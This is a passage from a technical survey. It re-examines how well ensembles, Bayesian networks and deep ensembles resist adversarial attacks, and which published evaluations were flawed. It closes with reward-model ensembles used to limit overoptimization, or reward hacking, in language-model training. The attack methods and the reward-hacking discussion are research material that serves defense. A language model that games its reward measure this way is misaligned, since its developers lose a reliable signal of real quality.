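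They claimed only that the method protects against transferred attacks. The attacker in their tests knew the architecture and training data but not the weights, so it crafted its attacks on a separately trained ensemble of five networks. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 0.03, the strongest attack they tested reduced accuracy to 8.6% for an ordinary ensemble of ResNet-20 networks and 50.0% for the diverse one. With a limit of 0.09, accuracy fell to 3.2% and 11.7%, respectively. Diversity training also lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.9% to 84.0%.

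An attacker who knows the weights can combine the members' gradients. Suppose N members have gradients of equal length and any two have cosine c. A step along the sum of the gradients raises each member's loss by the fraction

√( (1 + (N − 1)c) / N )

of what a step of the same length could achieve against that member alone. With five members and perpendicular gradients (c = 0), this is 45%, so the attacker has to move about 2.2 times as far. Undefended networks leave plenty of room for that. He and colleagues needed an average distance of only 0.214 to fool one on CIFAR-10, and 2.2 times this is 0.48, while a budget of 8/255 per pixel allows up to 1.74. The calculation assumes that the losses are linear, but it suggests why perpendicular gradients offer limited protection. The members can differ in thousands of directions while the attacker needs only one that works on all of them.

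The same arithmetic applies to a targeted attack, which moves all the members towards the same label and so doesn't necessarily make them disagree. Ordinary networks may have nearly perpendicular gradients even without diversity training. The ImageNet networks in the previous section did, but joint attacks on them transferred.

Negative cosines between the members' gradients would hinder a gradient-based attack more. Five gradients of equal length cancel exactly if every pair has a cosine of −0.25. The average loss then has no gradient at the original image, so an attack that starts there and follows the gradient has no direction for its first step. But an adversarial example may still exist nearby, where the gradients point in other directions.

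### When hidden gradients look like robustness

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients do not lead towards nearby adversarial examples. Gradient-based attacks then fail, and the model looks more robust than it is. Ensembles are prone to gradient masking because they combine several outputs, sometimes with steps that are hard to differentiate.

A prominent recent case is Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They noticed that after an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the network's intermediate layers still contain mostly dog-like features. They therefore trained a small classifier on each of several layers and treated these classifiers as an ensemble. Their network also receives several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. They wanted an "anti-Goodhart ensemble", meaning one whose combined score remains reliable when somebody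 optimizes against it, and proposed a rule called CrossMax for combining the layers' scores:

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that one overconfident layer cannot dominate.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it, so that one extreme score cannot make the class win.
3. For each class, keep the third-highest score across the layers, and choose the class for which this is greatest. (For an ensemble of separate networks, they used the median.)

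They reported accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, without using adversarial training. They measured both against AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, at a budget of 8/255.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, 2024) first checked whether the original attack was strong enough. They replaced the network's final layer with one built so that every test image had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack. It found one only 60% of the time. They also plotted the loss around an image and found many sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they fixed or averaged out the random noise.

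CrossMax also complicates the attack. The score of a class depends mostly on whichever layer currently ranks third, and if a step changes that layer's score enough, another layer takes its place. This shifting target mainly hinders the search for adversarial examples without removing them, though Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw it as an advantage. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average during the attack, then tested the resulting images on the full defense. The table shows the defense's accuracy in percent as they improved their attack. Each row after PGD adds to the attack in the row before.

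| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More averaging, tuned steps and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Combining this attack with a second one lowered the accuracies to 10.9% and 13.6%. Zhang and colleagues used 100 test images from each dataset and repeated every measurement ten times. They trained their networks with the public code, because the larger models behind the 72% claim were not available. In an earlier version of their evaluation, Fort found a bug that made some perturbations ten times too large. The figures above come from the corrected version.

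The result refutes the claimed accuracy but does not show whether the intermediate layers agreed on the wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues did not report how much the layers disagreed on the attacked images, so readers cannot tell whether disagreement could have served as a warning.

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) shows that a diverse ensemble can resist a weak attack without being robust. It tested ensembles that answer each query with a randomly chosen member. When the members shared an architecture and had ordinary training, standard PGD found images that fooled all of them. A more diverse ensemble resisted the same PGD attack, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to slightly below the average accuracy of its members under attack.

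### Smoother members agree more

One response to spiky losses is to train smoother networks. The usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, L. When the input moves by a distance r, the output changes by at most L·r. A smaller L makes a single network harder to attack, because the attacker has to move the input further to produce the same change in the output.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, found that lowering the Lipschitz constant of an ensemble's members makes adversarial examples transfer between them more often. An ensemble therefore gains less from smoothness than a single network does.

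Smoothness also limits disagreement. Suppose two members give a training input the same score, and each member's score can change by at most L·r within a distance r of that input. Their scores within that distance can then differ by at most 2L·r. A disagreement test that flags only larger differences can't flag any input there, even though both scores may be wrong by as much as L·r in the same direction.

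Making the members less smooth isn't a solution either, because misaligned gradients at one point then say little about nearby points. Suppose an attacker takes a step of length r along one member's gradient. The loss of a second member rises by at most

r · (length of its gradient) · (cosine between the gradients) + B·r²/2

where B limits how quickly the second member's gradient can change. (B measures the smoothness of the gradient, while L measures the smoothness of the output.) If B is large, the last term can be large even when the cosine is zero. A developer therefore wants members with smooth losses and different gradients, but smoother members tend to become more alike.

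Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's remedy, LOTOS, works on the layers' weights. Each layer stretches some input directions more than others, and LOTOS trains corresponding layers in different members so that the directions they stretch most are perpendicular. A perturbation that one member amplifies strongly will then have less effect on the others. LOTOS reduces the extra transfer that smoothness causes, but the formula for joint attacks still applies, so an attacker can look for a direction that has a moderate effect on every member.

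### Where diversity still helps

The case for diversity is strongest when the attacker cannot see the ensemble's weights. Kariyappa and Qureshi's improvement from 8.6% to 50.0% is a real gain against the attacks of 2019, but those attacks are much weaker than the newer transfer methods described in the previous section. The result doesn't show whether the ensembles would resist the newer methods.

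An attacker without access to the weights can also use the ensemble's predictions to create attacks. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) relabeled training images with the defense's predictions, trained a new network on these labels, and used it to create attacks. They tested nine defenses, including ADP and the code-based ensemble, and seven improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network.

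Diversity may also add to the benefits of adversarial training. Pang and colleagues reported that ADP raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ensemble under PGD from 32.8% to 36.2% at a budget of 0.02. Kariyappa and Qureshi combined their gradient term with training on attacks made against other networks. The combination raised one type of ensemble's accuracy under a transferred momentum attack from 59.9% to 66.9% at a budget of 0.03, and from 38.6% to 55.4% at 0.09. Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed about 78% on CIFAR-10 after light adversarial training.

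These gains are plausible but need stronger tests. The ADP figures come from the same ten-step attacks that had overstated its accuracy without adversarial training, and the 78% comes from AutoAttack, which had overstated CrossMax's robustness. Tramèr and colleagues found that adding any of several other defenses to adversarial training made networks less robust than adversarial training alone. The 78% would also exceed the roughly 75% reached by the best classifier in Bunzel's benchmark.

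### Certificates for labels and for disagreement

A certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks because it is a proof covering every input within some distance of an image. Zhang and colleagues list certification among the established approaches to robustness, along with adversarial training and randomized smoothing. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, perhaps 1,000, and returns the most common label. It can give a certificate that holds with high probability.

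Suppose the noise in each pixel is Gaussian with standard deviation s, and the most common label wins on a share p of the noisy copies. A standard result guarantees that this label will stay the same within a straight-line distance of

s · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. With s = 0.25 and p = 84%, the certified radius is 0.25. With p = 99%, it is 0.58.

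An ensemble can increase this radius by making its predictions vary less from one noisy copy to the next. Suppose each member's margin, meaning its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, is Gaussian over the noisy copies, with a mean equal to its standard deviation, so the label is correct on 84% of the copies. If the members' margins have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four members reduces the standard deviation by 21%, according to the variance formula given earlier. This raises the certified radius from 0.25 to 0.32, and independent margins would raise it to 0.50. Diversity therefore helps here, provided that the members make different mistakes on noisy copies.

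But this certificate guarantees only that the ensemble's label stays the same within the certified radius. If the ensemble misclassifies the original image, it will also misclassify every input the certificate covers. When an attacker goes beyond the radius, all the members may switch to the same wrong label, so disagreement is not guaranteed to rise.

A disagreement test would instead have to be reliable within r, in the sense of the earlier theorem about detectors. One certified member is enough. If that member classifies the original image correctly and its label cannot change within r, it will disagree with the others whenever they switch to a wrong label, so a rule that accepts only unanimous labels will never accept a wrong one within r. The certified member can differ from image to image, so an ensemble whose members are certified on different images can protect more images than any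 single member.

Under the unanimity rule, an attacker who only wants an image rejected needs to fool just one member. The rule also rejects ordinary images whenever one member makes a mistake that the others don't share. The three ADP networks had error rates of 9.34%, 9.34% and 9.92% on clean CIFAR-10 images, so at least one of them was wrong on between 9.9% and 28.6% of images. The ensemble's averaged prediction, which accepts every image, was wrong on 6.56%.

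## Attacks on the uncertainty of Bayesian networks and deep ensembles

The ensembles in the previous section were trained with a special objective that made their members differ. A Bayesian network instead samples its members from the posterior over weights, and these samples should disagree about inputs unlike the training data. Re-tests have found errors in prominent experiments behind the claim that this disagreement exposes adversarial examples, and in others behind the claim that averaging over the posterior makes a network hard to attack.

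### The case for posterior uncertainty

Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. If an adversarial perturbation pushes an image out of that part, models drawn from the posterior should disagree about it. In 2017, Feinman and colleagues used dropout sampling to build an early detector based on this idea.

Smith and Gal asked which kind of uncertainty a detector of adversarial inputs should use. They blended pairs of handwritten digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels gives two overlaid digits, unlike anything in the training data. Blending the digits inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, gives a realistic digit that could be either of two numbers. Total uncertainty rose for both kinds of blend, but disagreement rose clearly only for the overlaid digits. Disagreement is therefore the better choice for a detector that should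 accept images that are merely ambiguous.

They then tested both measures on photographs of cats and dogs. Their network was a large image classifier with dropout before its new final layer, and they drew 20 dropout samples for each image. The detector had to rank attacked images above a mixture of clean images and images with random noise. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance) for an attack budget of 10/255.

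| Attack | Total uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Repeated gradient steps | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Under the two stronger attacks, total uncertainty was almost always lower on the attacked images than on the others, while disagreement tended to be higher. This seemed good evidence that disagreement could detect attacks that total uncertainty missed.

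### Errors in the dropout experiment

Feng and colleagues examined the code for this experiment and found three errors:

- **Batch statistics.** Some layers rescale their inputs using averages. At test time these averages should be fixed, but the code recalculated them for each batch. Since clean, noisy and attacked images went through in separate batches, the detector could have picked up which batch an image came from.
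- **Ruined noisy images.** The code clipped the noisy images to pixel values between 0 and 1, although the scale ran to 255. This erased most of their content and left them looking much alike, and the dropout samples agreed about them.
- **A weakened attack.** The attack applied one mathematical step twice, an error that recurs in other experiments below.

The clipping error alone could account for much of the result. Suppose half of the images the detector should accept were noisy, and these all had lower disagreement than every attacked image. The AUC on that half would be 1, so an overall AUC of 0.71 would imply an AUC of only 0.42 on the clean half, which is worse than guessing.

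After correcting the errors, Feng and colleagues rejected the most uncertain images first and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy stayed flat or fell as they rejected more, so the detector was no better than chance. Disagreement worked no better than total uncertainty. They also designed a stronger attack, which first fooled the network with dropout switched off and then used 40 steps to lower the uncertainty of the full dropout network. This attack reduced accuracy to 2% and evaded the detector.

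Smith and Gal had already found a weakness of dropout that may explain such failures. They trained an autoencoder to compress digits to two numbers so they could map the network's uncertainty. The map had holes where the network was confident about images that resembled no digit, including a meaningless shape it labeled as a 2. They suggest that dropout samples the posterior near a single solution and misses others that fit the data equally well. Combining several dropout networks with different initial weights filled some of the holes. They left attacks on the combined model for later work.

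Accounts of the first attack on Feinman's dropout detector differ. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested it and nine other detection methods with attacks designed to evade them. Smith and Gal call it a partial exception to the general failure, while Feng and colleagues say the attack broke it. Both can be true if the attack succeeded but had to change the images more than it did for other detectors. Smith and Gal also conclude from their own tests that dropout networks are harder to attack, but their success rates don't support this. Repeated gradient steps at 10/255 changed the label on 92% of images when the network used dropout and 75% when it didn't.

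### Why gradients can cancel in a Bayesian average

A separate line of work claims that a Bayesian network gives gradient attacks nothing to follow. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, prove a version of this claim that Carbone and colleagues had conjectured in 2020. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose natural inputs lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole input space, as MNIST digits do because their corner pixels are always black. If a network has zero loss everywhere on the surface, its loss doesn't change along the surface. Any remaining gradient must point off it.
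2. The data say nothing about how the network should behave off the surface. For every infinitely wide network that fits the data, there is another that fits equally well and has the opposite slope off the surface.
3. If the posterior gives such opposites equal weight, their slopes cancel in the average.

To prove the third step, they use the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Its average prediction at an input x is a weighted sum of similarities between x and each training input xᵢ. Suppose the similarity is some function g of the dot product x·xᵢ. When x moves in a direction v, each term changes at the rate

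g′(x·xᵢ) · (v·xᵢ)

If the training inputs all lie in a linear subspace and v is perpendicular to it, then v·xᵢ is zero for every i, so the average prediction has no slope in the direction of v. The proof for similarities that depend on distance works the same way.

Although the average slope vanishes, the slopes of individual draws still vary, so the draws should disagree about inputs off the surface. The slopes on x₃ in the earlier three-member example behave this way. The shared slope on x₂ is the kind of error that an ideal posterior wouldn't have.

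The theorem assumes infinitely wide networks, the exact posterior and a flat surface. Bortolussi and colleagues expect it to hold approximately if the surface is nearly flat around each input. The theorem also applies only at points on the surface, but PGD usually starts from a random point nearby, where the average slope may not be zero. They acknowledge that even a tiny slope can be enough for an attack, because FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient component. A zero gradient at the original image also doesn't rule out an adversarial example close by.

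The cancellation also needs many draws. Suppose 100 features are constant in the training data, and each posterior draw has an independent Gaussian slope on each of them, with mean zero. In an ensemble of five draws, the average slope on a feature is typically 45% (1/√5) as large as a single draw's. An attacker who can see the five draws can shift each feature in the direction that raises the average score. All five scores then rise together, by about four times the standard deviation among them, while the score from a fresh posterior draw would not rise on average. So even if the members share no errors and come from the exact posterior, a joint attack on a small ensemble can make them largely agree.

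### Testing the theorem

Bortolussi and colleagues first tested the cancellation on two-dimensional data that lay on a straight line. They trained 512-unit networks with HMC and with ordinary training. The average slope off the line was between 0.01 and 0.05 for the HMC networks, depending on the assumed noise in the data, and 0.12 for the ordinary network. The slopes along the line were all between 1.2 and 1.6. Widening the HMC networks from 16 to 512 units reduced the slope off the line, as the theorem predicts.

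They then attacked networks trained on MNIST, with a budget of 0.1 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. PGD failed on 86.4% of images for the HMC network, 50.8% for a variational network and 33.4% for an ordinary one. Variational methods use an optimizer to fit a simpler distribution to the posterior. A gradient-free attack, which estimates slopes by comparing the network's outputs on slightly different images, was also much less effective against the Bayesian networks.

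When Feng and colleagues re-tested the published method, almost all of the claimed robustness disappeared. The table gives accuracy on MNIST in percent.

| Posterior | No attack, re-test | FGSM, reported | FGSM, re-test | PGD, reported | PGD, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.89 | 96.0 | 11.62 | 97.0 | 2.19 |
| Variational | 97.35 | 93.6 | 51.45 | 93.8 | 0.07 |

They traced the original results to three problems in how the attack calculated its gradients.

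**Double softmax.** Softmax turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. Standard attack software is written for raw scores and applies softmax itself, but a Bayesian network outputs an average of probabilities. Applying softmax to these again makes them much more uniform. With ten classes, a probability of 100% becomes 23%, and the other nine become 8.5% each. The attack's loss then stays between 1.46 and 2.46 however wrong the network is, instead of being able to grow without limit.

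An attack that averages the gradients of each posterior draw's loss, instead of averaging the draws' predictions first, can give too much weight to draws it has already fooled. Suppose there are two classes, and one draw gives the correct label a probability of 99% while another gives it 1%. The attack has already fooled the second draw, so it should concentrate on the first. But the gradient of each draw's loss is proportional to one minus the probability the draw gives the correct label. If the raw scores of both draws are equally sensitive to the input, averaging the gradients gives the second draw 99 times as much influence as the first. Averaging the probabilities before taking the gradient gives them equal influence.

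The networks' raw scores were so large that the computer often rounded the gradients to exactly zero, which left the attack unable to change the image. To avoid this, Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while searching for adversarial images, then tested those images on the unchanged network.

The re-test used a budget of 0.3, so the 2.19% isn't directly comparable with the 86.4% at a budget of 0.1. But Feng and colleagues also attacked their own networks with smaller budgets and found no clear advantage for the Bayesian ones. They did not repeat the gradient-free attack. The original attack might have failed for a reason similar to the gradient attacks, because a network whose probabilities are rounded to 0 and 1 gives the same output for slightly different images.

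They dispute the claim that the theorem explains what happens in finite networks, but not the theorem itself. A Bayesian defense that Jiaru Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021 had similar problems. Its evaluation used the gradient of one randomly chosen network and a step size of 10,000, although a normal step is smaller than the perturbation budget. With a corrected evaluation, the defense's accuracy on MNIST under FGSM at a budget of 0.3 fell from 25.3% to 8.6%.

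Simple checks would have revealed most of these errors. Feng and colleagues recommend tracking the size of the gradient during an attack and raising the budget until the network fails. They also suggest attacking one fixed draw from the posterior, which is an ordinary network and should have no special protection.

### Attacking the label and the uncertainty together

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with HMC and three approximate methods: dropout, a variational method that gives each weight its own independent Gaussian distribution, and a function-space method. The function-space method fits a distribution to the network's outputs rather than its weights, and they regard it as the best of the approximations. They attacked small convolutional networks on MNIST digits and on FashionMNIST, which has clothing images in the same format. On CIFAR-10 they used a larger network,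 for which HMC is too slow.

None of the posteriors prevented attacks from changing the predicted labels. A 40-step PGD attack reduced the HMC network's accuracy from 99.26% to 0.57% on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, and from 92.33% to 6.73% on FashionMNIST at a budget of 0.1. An ordinary network of the same design had accuracies of 1.10% and 8.02% under attack.

To test whether uncertainty could still flag the attacked images, they designed a two-stage attack called PGD+:

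1. For 40 steps, raise the loss on the label that the network gave the original image, so that the attack needs no knowledge of the true label.
2. For another 40 steps, lower the total uncertainty, while staying within the same budget around the original image.

This worked better than using all 80 steps on the label or optimizing a weighted sum of both objectives. Each step used 10 posterior samples, and the final predictions used 100.

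They scored the results by average selective accuracy. The test set is half clean and half attacked images. The system rejects the most uncertain images first, and the score is its accuracy on the remaining ones, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the network labels every clean image correctly and every attacked one wrongly, its accuracy is 50% before any rejections. Accuracy then rises to 100% if it rejects all the attacked images first, falls to 0% if it rejects all the clean images first, and stays at 50% if it rejects images at random.

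The worst possible score is about 15.3 and the best is about 84.7. Feng and colleagues give 12.5 and 87.5 because they assume that accuracy changes in a straight line as the system rejects images. It actually follows a curve, because the number of remaining images shrinks. After the system rejects half of the attacked images, for example, two thirds of the rest are clean, whereas a straight line would give three quarters. The lowest scores below are therefore slightly closer to the worst possible score than the original scale suggests.

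| Posterior | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | FashionMNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.16 | 60.16 | 47.73 | 41.30 | not tested |
| Dropout | 24.58 | 27.33 | 31.92 | 28.89 | 19.73 |
| Independent Gaussian weights | 35.28 | 20.28 | 30.68 | 24.92 | 19.89 |
| Function-space | 38.79 | 17.52 | 30.94 | 24.17 | 20.09 |

For the three approximate methods, a system that relied on uncertainty would mostly have rejected clean images and kept attacked ones. The scores were far below 50 even under plain PGD, which did not target uncertainty. This fits the earlier point that an attack which produces a confident wrong answer also limits disagreement. But under FGSM, the scores on MNIST were 75 to 89, so testing with FGSM alone would have made uncertainty look effective.

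The approximate methods can generate new draws for every prediction, so the attack can't have relied only on quirks of the draws it used. Most models in the approximate posterior must have shared the wrong answers, so drawing more of them would be unlikely to expose the errors.

These scores are based on total uncertainty. Disagreement could rank the images differently, but the corrected cats-and-dogs experiment tested disagreement separately and found no benefit. An average over all rejection rates also doesn't show how many attacked images a threshold would catch if it rejected only 5% of clean ones.

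### Whether HMC keeps a useful signal

HMC is the exception in the table. Its score of 60.16 on MNIST is about 29% of the way from random rejection to a perfect detector. On FashionMNIST its score is below 50, but well above those of the approximate methods. This may be because a more accurate posterior includes draws that the attack can't bring into agreement. Bortolussi and colleagues cite Bekasov and Murray (2018), who found that adversarial examples tended to have high uncertainty under HMC on an artificial dataset.

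The attack on HMC may also have been too weak. If the gradients of 100 posterior draws had nothing in common, a step based on 10 of them would raise the average loss by only 32% (√(10/100)) as much as an equally long step based on all 100. Choosing new draws at each step makes up for some of this shortfall, and the shortfall is smaller when the gradients share a component. But the second stage made little progress against HMC, lowering its score by only 3 points on MNIST, compared with 21 for the function-space method. Feng and colleagues saw no need for more draws because 10 were enough to break the networks' accuracy, but finding the least uncertain wrong answer may require more.

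The quality of the HMC posterior is uncertain too. The appendix describes a network trained on 10,000 MNIST images with about 96% accuracy, while the main results list 99.26%. It also mentions HMC only for MNIST, although the results include FashionMNIST. According to the appendix, each new draw took 20 steps of size 0.001. With the usual HMC settings, a weight the data don't constrain would then move by about 0.02 per draw, or about 0.2 over 100 draws. Unless the prior is very narrow, this is too little to explore the values such a weight could take. Disagreement on unfamiliar inputs should come from these unconstrained weights.

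The HMC network also appears to have been less confident on clean digits. It labeled nearly all of them correctly, but its average loss was 0.20, compared with at most 0.02 for the other methods. The score of 60.16 may therefore reflect this particular HMC run as much as the true posterior. A more convincing test would run HMC for longer, attack all of its draws at once from many starting points, and then measure disagreement on draws the attacker had not used.

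Feng and colleagues credit Grosse and colleagues (2018) with the first successful attack on a Bayesian detector, which targeted both the accuracy and the uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier. This shows that the vulnerability isn't confined to dropout or even to neural networks. It doesn't show whether a detector with an exact posterior would also be vulnerable, because Gaussian processes need approximations for classification. They have an exact posterior for numerical predictions, which could provide a cleaner test.

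### Making unfamiliar inputs look familiar

The attacks described so far started from ordinary images, but an optimizer can also start from an input unlike anything in the training data, where disagreement is supposed to work best. Feng and colleagues mixed MNIST digits with clothing pictures, which a digit classifier can only get wrong. Without an attack, uncertainty separated the two almost perfectly, with scores of about 84 for all four posteriors. They then used PGD to lower the total uncertainty on the clothing pictures, leaving the digits unchanged.

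The scores fell to between 15 and 20 for the approximate methods and to 47 for HMC. When the training data was clothing and the unfamiliar images were digits, HMC scored 45 and the others between 15 and 21. On CIFAR-10, where the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, all three approximate methods scored 15.2 to 15.3. That is about as low as the score can go, so nearly every attacked house number had lower measured uncertainty than nearly every ordinary photograph. The attacker only needed agreement on some label, no matter which.

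*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* explored the same idea with much smaller changes. It trained a variational network with two hidden layers of ten units each on MNIST and used images of letters as the unfamiliar inputs. One version of its attack pushes the average prediction towards a chosen target, and another pushes the whole predicted distribution towards one. The target gives every class the same probability to raise uncertainty, or gives one class all the probability to lower it.

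At a straight-line distance of 0.5, raising the network's uncertainty on digits made it nearly useless for telling digits from letters. Lowering its uncertainty on letters was harder, but worked increasingly well with larger changes. A likely reason is that disagreement among posterior draws adds to uncertainty, so an attack can raise uncertainty without moving them all in the same direction. To lower total uncertainty, it has to make nearly all the draws confident in the same class. The starting images may also explain part of the difference, because the attack raised uncertainty on digits and lowered it on letters.

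This result is compatible with how easily Feng and colleagues lowered uncertainty. A change of 0.3 in each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image adds up to a straight-line distance of 8.4, about 17 times as far. Uncertainty may become easy to hide only with larger changes. An attacker who only wants the system to reject good inputs can probably succeed with a much smaller change.

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) developed an attack that raises a network's uncertainty about images it labels correctly and lowers its uncertainty about those it labels wrongly. Feng and colleagues describe the attack as applying to ordinary networks and to dropout. According to the title of Galil and El-Yaniv's paper, the attack doesn't harm accuracy, so a developer who monitors only accuracy wouldn't notice it. Unlike PGD+, it requires the true labels, which determine whether to raise or lower the uncertainty for each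 image.

### How much the attacker has to know

In a simple enough model, disagreement is hard to manipulate. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* includes a linear regression with two independent inputs, where the variance of a prediction is

noise variance + xᵀΛ⁻¹x

The second term is the disagreement between posterior draws, which shrinks with more data because the matrix Λ grows. With n training points and the priors used there, it is roughly the squared length of x divided by n + 1. For 1,000 points it is negligible compared with the noise, so an attacker can barely change the total variance. For 10 points, quadrupling the total variance from its level near the center of the data would require an x of length nearly 6, and an attack that could move x by 2 fell short. In this model, disagreement rises in every direction away from the center of the data, so an optimizer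 can't move far from the center without raising it.

When the two inputs were strongly correlated (0.98), the attack could raise the variance even with 1,000 training points. Such data cover one direction poorly, and moving in that direction changes the disagreement more. The same work also tested an attacker who had a different sample of data from the same source and assumed a different prior. This attacker could shift the average prediction almost as well as one with full knowledge when the changes were small, but failed to increase the variance at any attack size.

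On a small Bayesian network that predicts wine quality, limiting the attacker's knowledge mattered less. The attacker tried to both double the average prediction and increase its uncertainty. Attacks still worked well without knowledge of the network's architecture, with only a third of the training data, or with only the seven most informative of the eleven features. They became much less effective only when the attacker was limited to the seven least informative features. So keeping the posterior secret may protect some models' uncertainty estimates, but it isn't a dependable defense.

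Feng and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the model and its posterior. They left open how well attacks from other models transfer to Bayesian networks. Their HMC results come from networks with only about 100,000 parameters and images of 28 by 28 pixels, so these results may not hold for larger networks.

### Deep ensembles

An attacker can treat the members of a deep ensemble as posterior draws, although the ensemble has no posterior in the strict sense. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* did this with very little change to its method for Bayesian networks. It reports the effect on the ensemble's total uncertainty only in a chart, with no numbers in the text, so the result mainly shows that the same attack can be used on both kinds of model.

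Zeng and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test by attacking the uncertainty of deep ensembles on inputs from outside the training domain. They also attacked Gaussian processes and another distance-based method. According to Feng and colleagues, the attacks left all these models unable to recognize unfamiliar inputs, the same failure found for Bayesian networks.

The theorem about cancelling gradients suggests why random initial weights may not be enough. The members' random slopes on constant inputs would partly cancel in the average, as they do for posterior draws, but the usual weight decay removes them. Training members on different random resamples of the data doesn't add the missing variety either, because, as Bortolussi and colleagues point out, resampling changes how networks behave along the surface of natural inputs, not off it.

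A deep ensemble with only five members is also no better protected against a joint attack than the five posterior draws in the earlier calculation. A fresh posterior draw could expose such an attack. The equivalent for a deep ensemble is to train another network without giving the attacker access to it, which takes as much compute as training any other member.

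## Language-model training against several reward models

The attackers in the previous sections searched for inputs that would make the models fail. Developers of language models run a similar search, but to find responses that score well on a learned measure of quality. Their search has no perturbation budget, so it can end up far from the examples used to train that measure.

A reward model is a language model whose last layer gives a score instead of predicting the next word. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a person's choice of the better one. When two responses score r₁ and r₂, the reward model's predicted probability that the first is better is

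1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Developers use the scores for best-of-K selection, described earlier, among a language model's responses, and for reinforcement learning, which trains the model to give high-scoring responses more often. The reinforcement learning algorithm is usually proximal policy optimization (PPO).

Both methods move away from the starting model. The usual measure of this change is the KL divergence, which compares how likely the new and old models are to produce the new model's responses. For best-of-K, the divergence is at most log K − (K − 1)/K, or 8.4 for K = 12,500. Reinforcement learning can go much further, so developers usually subtract a KL penalty, which is a multiple of the divergence, from the reward. If the search goes too far, the score keeps rising while the real quality falls, which is called overoptimization or reward hacking.

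Two reward models can agree on every comparison and still give the same response very different scores, which also complicates the measurement of disagreement. This happens because the formula above depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt changes none of a model's predictions. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) reduced this problem by adding a small training term that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

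### Disagreement on responses nobody optimized

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) measured how well disagreement tracks error on ordinary text. They trained ensembles of reward models to compare summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Every member started from the same pretrained language model with a new, randomly initialized final layer. In most runs, each member trained on its own random half of the comparisons.

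To have a ground truth, they trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as correct. They then trained the ensembles on a subset of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42 members. Even the best ensemble's disagreement therefore accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error.

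Gleave and Irving also used disagreement to choose 4,096 comparisons for training a reward model. The model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* later tested the same idea in a small pilot, training language models on prompts on which judges disagreed strongly. The gain over random prompts was 0.023 points on a held-out judge's scale, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so three training runs were too few to tell whether choosing prompts by disagreement helps.

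In these results, disagreement was already a weak warning before any search. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. They suggested that thousands of members might be enough, but this extrapolates far beyond the 42 they tested.

### Five reward models and a gold standard

Human raters are expensive, so Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, replaced them with a larger "gold" reward model, a design Gao, Schulman and Hilton had introduced the year before. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, while the ensemble members in the main tests each had 44 million. A language model wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model picked the better one. In some runs Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of these choices to imitate disagreement among human raters.

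The five members had identical training data and the same pretrained model. They differed only in the random initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Coste and colleagues compared three objectives:

- **Average.** The mean of the five scores.
- **Worst case.** The lowest of the five scores, so that a bad response gets a high score only if every member overrates it.
- **Variance-penalized.** The mean minus λ times the variance.

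In best-of-K selection with up to 12,500 candidates, the worst-case and variance-penalized objectives showed no overoptimization. Without flipped labels, these two objectives and the plain average all raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average result for a single reward model. With flipped labels, the gain was up to about 75%, but the plain average overoptimized.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and variance-penalized objectives reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss in gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final result noticeably worse. The ensemble therefore allowed a weaker limit on how far the language model moved from its starting point, but some limit was still necessary.

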